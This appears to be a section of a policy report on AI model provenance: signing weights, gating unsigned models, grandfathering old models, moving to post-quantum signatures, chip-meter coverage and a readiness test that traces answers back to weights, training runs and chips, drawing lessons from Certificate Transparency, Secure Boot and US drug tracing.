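Staff usually know which models the organisation bought, but they know less about those an engineer downloaded for a trial. A program can search the organisation's storage for weight files, compute their digests and group identical copies. Suppose a hospital's purchasing records list 12 models and the search finds 31 different ones. The hospital then needs to find out who uses each of the 19 unlisted models, which tools it can operate and who can still change it. A file search won't find a model inside a scanner or a telephone system,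 so the hospital also has to ask its suppliers.

Most chips are easier to list because they have few owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by then at about 20 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one NVIDIA H100. Other owners therefore still held about 5.8 million H100-equivalents.

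The hospital might sort its systems like this:

| System | Possible harm | Ease of change | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Clinic, which sends email and edits records | High | Easy | Converts it first |
| Model in a scanner whose maker has closed | High | Hard | Limits its network access now and sets a replacement date |
| Model that drafts staff rotas | Low | Easy | Converts it at the next ordinary update |
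| Old transcription model on an isolated machine | Low | Hard | Leaves it alone until a fixed removal date |

New systems come before old ones because each new system that doesn't meet the requirements adds to the backlog. Suppose a company runs 200 unsigned models, adds 10 a month and has enough staff to convert 15 a month. It will finish in just over 13 months if the new models are already signed, but in 40 months if they aren't, because the backlog will shrink by only five a month.

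Google's Chrome browser followed this order with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The logs let a website's owner notice a certificate issued to an impostor. O'Brien (2018), in *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Chrome and CT Day in London*, explains that Chrome's rule requiring certificates to be logged covered only those issued after 30 April 2018. Chrome had already applied the rule to smaller groups of certificates. From June 2016, for example, it required logging of all new certificates from one company, Symantec, according to Google.

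Website operators could also test their new certificates in Chrome 67, one version before Chrome began blocking. An AI gate needs a similar test period before it starts refusing models. Suppose the hospital's servers load models 2,000 times a day and the gate would have refused 100 of those loads. If 95 of the failures come from one supplier's expired certificate, a call to that supplier will fix nearly all of them. Tan and colleagues plan to count how often staff ask for exceptions and how many quarantine notices list what to fix, and the hospital could collect both figures during the test period. It should announce the end date on the first day, because few people hurry to act on warnings if they don't expect refusals to follow.

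Refusals can then begin with the riskiest systems. When the gate refuses a new version, the server should return to the last signed version so that doctors don't lose the service. In an emergency, two named people could allow a 24-hour exception, which would be recorded in the log.

### What a signature on an old model can prove

Suppose the hospital has used a model called Birch since 2024, and the developer first signs the model's files in January 2027. From then on, anyone can check that a copy of Birch matches what the developer signed. But if an intruder altered the files in 2025, the developer has signed the altered version. The signature also can't show which data or how much computing the developer used to train Birch.

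Other evidence can fill some of the gap:

| Evidence | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The signed file list, deposited with an outsider in January 2027 | The files have not changed since that date |
| A customer's backup from 2024 with the same digests | The files have not changed since the backup |
| Cloud bills and job records from 2024 | Roughly how much computing the developer used, though perhaps for other models too |
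| The developer's account, written in 2027 | What the developer is now willing to sign |

The statement of provenance should give the dates of training and signing, and mark each claim as recorded at the time or reconstructed later. Without those labels, a buyer could easily mistake a signed account reconstructed later for a record made during training.

Drug regulators have faced the same problem with stock already in warehouses. The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires an identifier on each package of most prescription drugs. FDA's *Grandfathering Policy for Packages and Homogenous Cases of Product* (2018) exempts packages without one if documents show that they were packaged before 27 November 2018. A record of a sale before that date is enough. Companies must still investigate suspicious exempt packages by other means.

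An AI rule could exempt an old model from the training log requirement, provided an outside record shows that the model existed before the cut-off. The developer would still have to sign the model, keep an audit trail and test for dangerous abilities. The record should come from outside because a developer with a newer, unlogged model has a reason to backdate it.

The exemption also needs an end date because a model, unlike a drug, can be used for as long as somebody keeps the files. After three years, say, the owner could have to replace the model or pay for a new outside evaluation. If the cut-off for qualifying is announced a year ahead, developers could spend that year training models without logs. A legislature could discourage this by requiring developers to keep whatever job records and data lists they already have from the day of the announcement. That costs little and doesn't require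 them to have foreseen the law.

For a model with no evidence of origin, Tan and colleagues recommend restricting the machine that runs it. The operator would give the machine as few permissions as possible, limit its network and file access, and send its logs to a central store. These restrictions don't establish where the model came from, but they limit the damage if it turns out to be malicious.

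### Old downloads and unsupported products

The publisher of an open-weight model can sign a list of the original files' digests today, so that people who downloaded the model years ago can check their copies against it. Repositories could do much of this in bulk by publishing dated digests from their stored histories. Compressed and further-trained copies still need signatures from whoever made them. Organisations that deploy a downloaded copy should be responsible for checking it.

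Unsupported products are harder to deal with because nobody is left to sign an update. This problem affected ordinary PCs in June 2026, when the 2011 certificates behind Secure Boot began to expire. Secure Boot checks the signature on the first software a computer runs. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC without the replacement certificates still starts and installs ordinary updates, but no longer gets new protection for the start-up process, including updated lists of software to reject. Some PCs also need new firmware from their maker, which may provide it only for models it still supports.

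Many people keep using products after support ends. Normal support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025, after which users had to join an extended programme to keep receiving certificates (Windows Report, *Windows Secure Boot Certificates Expire in 2026, Microsoft Warns of Update Risks*). Three months later, Windows 10 still accounted for 36% of Windows use, according to Statcounter figures reported by TechRadar (2026).

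The hospital's scanner is in the same position. If staff can reach the model's files, the hospital can sign them itself, but its signature proves only that the files haven't changed since signing. If staff can't reach them, a small computer between the scanner and the network can record each image going in and each finding coming out. It also has to be clear when a system can no longer receive the list of withdrawn models. Otherwise, a gate that last updated its list in 2026 would go on approving a model that the developer withdrew in 2028.

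### Moving the signatures to post-quantum cryptography

The danger for a signature is forgery once a large quantum computer exists, whereas Mosca's inequality concerns stored secrets. The computer's owner could work out any developer's private key from the public one, sign a harmful model with it and date the signature 2026.

The remedy is also the same as for a stolen key. Before such a quantum computer exists, each developer should place its old file lists and signatures in an independent log that uses a post-quantum scheme. Developers don't need to recompute the digests of a terabyte of weights, because cryptographers expect SHA-256 to withstand quantum computers.

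NIST published its first two standards for post-quantum signatures in August 2024, so developers can start switching now. They should first update the programs that check signatures, then sign new models with both the old scheme and a new one, and later stop accepting models signed only with the old one. If a developer dropped the old signature before these programs were updated, the outdated ones would reject its models.

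The new signatures are larger. One of NIST's schemes, at its middle security level, produces signatures of about 3,300 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve scheme. The extra size doesn't matter for a model, which needs only one signature. But an AI service with a million agent tasks a day might write 37 million log entries, and signing each would add about 122 gigabytes a day, over three times the size of the entries. If the service chained the entries and signed the latest digest once a second, the signatures would take less than 0.3 gigabytes a day. A crash could then leave up to a second of entries unsigned, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

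Chips are the slowest part of a deployed system to change. Ansari cites the Confidential Computing Consortium's warning that when a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. One design in Ansari's taxonomy, a combined meter and off-switch, uses circuits for elliptic-curve signatures and stores the public keys in permanent memory. Meters like this might not be in enough chips until the 2030s, so a design started today should include a post-quantum scheme from the beginning.

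### How fast new chips replace old ones

Server logs and outside meters can cover chips that are already running, but meters inside chips reach the world's data centres only as fast as new chips do. Suppose the world's computing capacity grows g-fold a year from the day every new chip starts to comply. After t years, total capacity is gᵗ times what it was on that day. The old chips still provide at most the original capacity, since some will break or be retired, so their share of the total is at most g⁻ᵗ.

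| Yearly growth | Old share after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 2.6-fold | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% |

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that total computing capacity had tripled during 2025 and would grow at a similar rate in 2026. Its more recent figures, published in *Data Insights*, are a little lower. On 18 November it reported that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and in October that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The October figure covers only new chips, but if that growth rate held, the total would eventually grow at the same rate.

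So 2.6 is a reasonable value for g today. Growth may slow, because spending on AI data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue without big changes in the economy. If g fell to 1.5, nearly a third of capacity would still be old after three years.

The formula also assumes that every new chip complies. If a tenth of them didn't, the share without working meters after three years of 2.6-fold annual growth would be about 15% instead of 6%.

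Older chips could still provide a lot of computing power even as a small share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. At 2.6-fold annual growth, that would reach roughly 42 million by the end of 2026. If every chip installed from January 2027 complied, the older chips would make up at most 6% of capacity by the end of 2029, but that could still be 42 million H100-equivalents.

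If 1% of the old chips, or 420,000, ran for 90 days at 400 trillion useful operations a second each, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is more than twice the training compute of Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time would take only about 3,200 chips, or one in 13,000 of the old chips.

Smugglers have probably diverted some chips already. Epoch AI found that trade data for 2024 and 2025 are consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. At an assumed $40,000 each, $3 billion buys 75,000 chips, enough for about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days if they ran at the same speed.

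Inspectors therefore need to keep track of old chips long after they become a small part of the total. Delaying the requirement from January 2027 to January 2028 would make that job larger, because another year of 2.6-fold growth would raise the old stock from 42 million chips to about 108 million.

### Four earlier conversions

| Conversion | Announced date | Actual date | Coverage | Main causes of delay |
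|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum cryptography | 2035, a goal the US government set in 2022 | Still under way | US government systems first | Standards took until 2024, and some cryptography sits in hardware |
| Certificate Transparency in Chrome | October 2017 | 30 April 2018, with blocking from about 24 July | Every new public website certificate | Other browsers, log operators and businesses needed time |
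| Secure Boot certificates | June 2026, a date fixed in 2011 | Expiry began on time, but replacement was incomplete in July 2026 | Most supported PCs, automatically | Faulty updates and PCs that makers no longer support |
| US prescription-drug tracing | November 2023, under a law of 2013 | May to November 2025 for most companies, November 2027 for small pharmacies | In September 2025, 93% of wholesalers and 70% of pharmacies in a survey had full data from most suppliers | Data errors, unreadable barcodes and different readings of one standard |

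The move to post-quantum cryptography, like the preparation for dangerous AI capabilities, has to be finished before the danger arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. But it only changes how people protect information they already have. An AI developer may also have to supply facts that nobody recorded, which a new algorithm can't recover.

Certificate Transparency was the quickest of the four. *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (Sleevi, 2017) moved the enforcement date by six months, partly so that other browsers' users would benefit and businesses would get better controls. Chrome could enforce the rule because websites can't easily do without Chrome's users, and the certificates exempt from the rule expired within a few years. Neither condition holds for AI, because people can run a model without going through any particular company and old weights never expire. The closest equivalent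 to a browser is a large repository or cloud provider, which could refuse unsigned uploads but couldn't affect copies elsewhere.

Microsoft had 15 years' notice that the first Secure Boot certificates would expire, and it alone was in charge of replacing them, yet the update still ran into trouble. According to its dated list of announcements (Microsoft, 2026), it published a playbook for IT departments in November 2025, seven months before the first expiry, and began updating PCs in January, starting with the types it was most confident about. On 29 June it published advice for people who couldn't update at all. In July, *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026) reported that Microsoft had blocked the update on some devices where it was failing, and that some older ones might never receive it.

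Microsoft could reach most of these computers through Windows Update, but no such channel exists for downloaded models. Windows Update also needs maintenance. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) warns that some of the company's certificates expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. A company that signs models should plan how to replace the key that protects its updates before it ships the first product that depends on that key.

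Drug tracing is the closest match because products pass through many companies, each relying on records from the one before. It is also the least encouraging on timing. In July 2024, eight months after the original deadline, a pharmacy trade group told the FDA that only 25% to 50% of manufacturers were sending accurate, complete data (RAPS, 2024). The FDA then set staggered deadlines of 27 May 2025 for manufacturers, 27 August for wholesalers and 27 November for larger pharmacies.

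Staggering the deadlines seems to have worked. In repeated surveys by the Partnership for DSCSA Governance, the industry body for drug tracing, the share of wholesalers that received complete data from at least 80% of their suppliers rose from 4% in June 2024 to 93% in September 2025 (*DSCSA Implementation Survey Results*, 2025). For pharmacies, it rose from 24% to 70%. The samples were small, with only 16 wholesalers in the last round, but RAPS (2025) also reported that most distributors met their deadline.

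AI deadlines could follow the same order, with developers first, then repositories and cloud providers, then large deployers. A hospital, for example, can't check a model's signature until the developer has signed it. Small deployers will probably need the most time. ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, the FDA gave small pharmacies another year to comply while it studies whether they can afford the software and fit it into their work. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* applies this extension to companies with 25 or fewer pharmacists and pharmacy technicians.

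The comparison with pharmacies is limited because a developer can sell a model to a thousand customers and still have it. Counting what comes in and what goes out can reveal a missing box of pills, but not an extra copy of a model.

Drug tracing also shows how a strict check can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Participants at a public meeting feared that small data errors would force pharmacies to quarantine genuine medicines and turn patients away (PDG, 2025). Some pharmacies had already reported delays affecting up to tens of thousands of prescriptions. A hospital that refused every AI model with an imperfect record could do similar harm, so it needs a measured false-alarm rate before it refuses any.

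### A readiness test

An organisation can test the whole conversion by picking answers that a deployed model gave and tracing each one back to the weights, the training run, the chips and the authorised user. Someone outside the team should choose the answers at random and without notice. Half should come from the audit trail and half from places where answers end up, such as the mail system or patients' files, because sampling only from the audit trail would never reveal an answer missing from it.

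The tester starts a clock and writes down every missing link. A trace for an email from Alder Clinic might look like this, with invented times:

| Link | Evidence | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to log entry | The mail server's message number | 4 minutes | Found |
| Entry to authorised user | Dr Okafor's account and credential | 6 minutes | Found |
| Entry to weights | Digest of Alder Clinic and a valid signature | 3 minutes | Found |
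| Weights to training runs | The firm's training log, and Alder's digest and run name | 50 minutes | Found |
| Training runs to chips | Compute logs with chip serial numbers | 2 days | Two of Alder's 60 daily entries missing |

This trace fails because two entries are missing and it took over two days. The hospital can't repair the last link by itself, since Alder's developer holds that compute log. An approved auditor could look up the entries and send back a signed result, so the hospital wouldn't need to see the developer's secrets.

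A chain of five links needs each one to be very reliable. If each link worked 98% of the time, independently of the others, only 90% of traces would be complete (0.98⁵). At 99%, about 95% would be. These pass marks are proposals, and a regulator might reasonably choose others:

| Measure | Pass mark | Smallest test that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete traces, all new systems | At least 95% | 59 answers with no missing link |
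| Complete traces, agents that can act outside the organisation | At least 99% | 299 answers with no missing link |
| Time for a trace | Nine in ten within an hour, all within 24 hours | The same answers |
| Altered or unsigned models that the gate refuses | At least 95% | 59 planted models, all refused |
| Properly signed models that the gate refuses | Under 0.1% | 2,995 loads with no refusal |
| False alarms from chip monitors | At most one a day per site that needs a person | 30 days of ordinary work |

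The test sizes for coverage and for the gate come from this calculation. If only 95% of answers were traceable, all 59 answers in a random sample would be traceable 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹), so a perfect score is good evidence that coverage is above 95%. An organisation that allows for a few failures has to test more answers.

The 24-hour limit is realistic by the standards of drug tracing. Manufacturers told the PDG meeting that less than 1% of data problems took longer than that to correct, often because of email and time zones. The 95% mark for coverage is harder to meet, and most organisations should expect to fail their first test. In September 2025, 22 months after the original deadline, 71% of the surveyed wholesalers had complete data for at least 95% of the products they bought. About four in ten pharmacies weren't checking the quality of the data they received.

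Old models need a separate score. A trace for Birch goes back only to the signature from January 2027, so counting it as a success would hide the missing training record. Leaving out models like Birch would let an organisation reach 95% by classifying systems that are hard to trace as old. The organisation should instead publish the share of answers that come from exempt models, and a regulator should expect that share to fall with each test.

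An organisation should not postpone the logs because it failed the test. If its signatures fail, it can keep its gate in warning mode for another three months while it fixes them. If an agent that can send messages or change records has no working audit trail, the organisation should remove those tools until the trail works.
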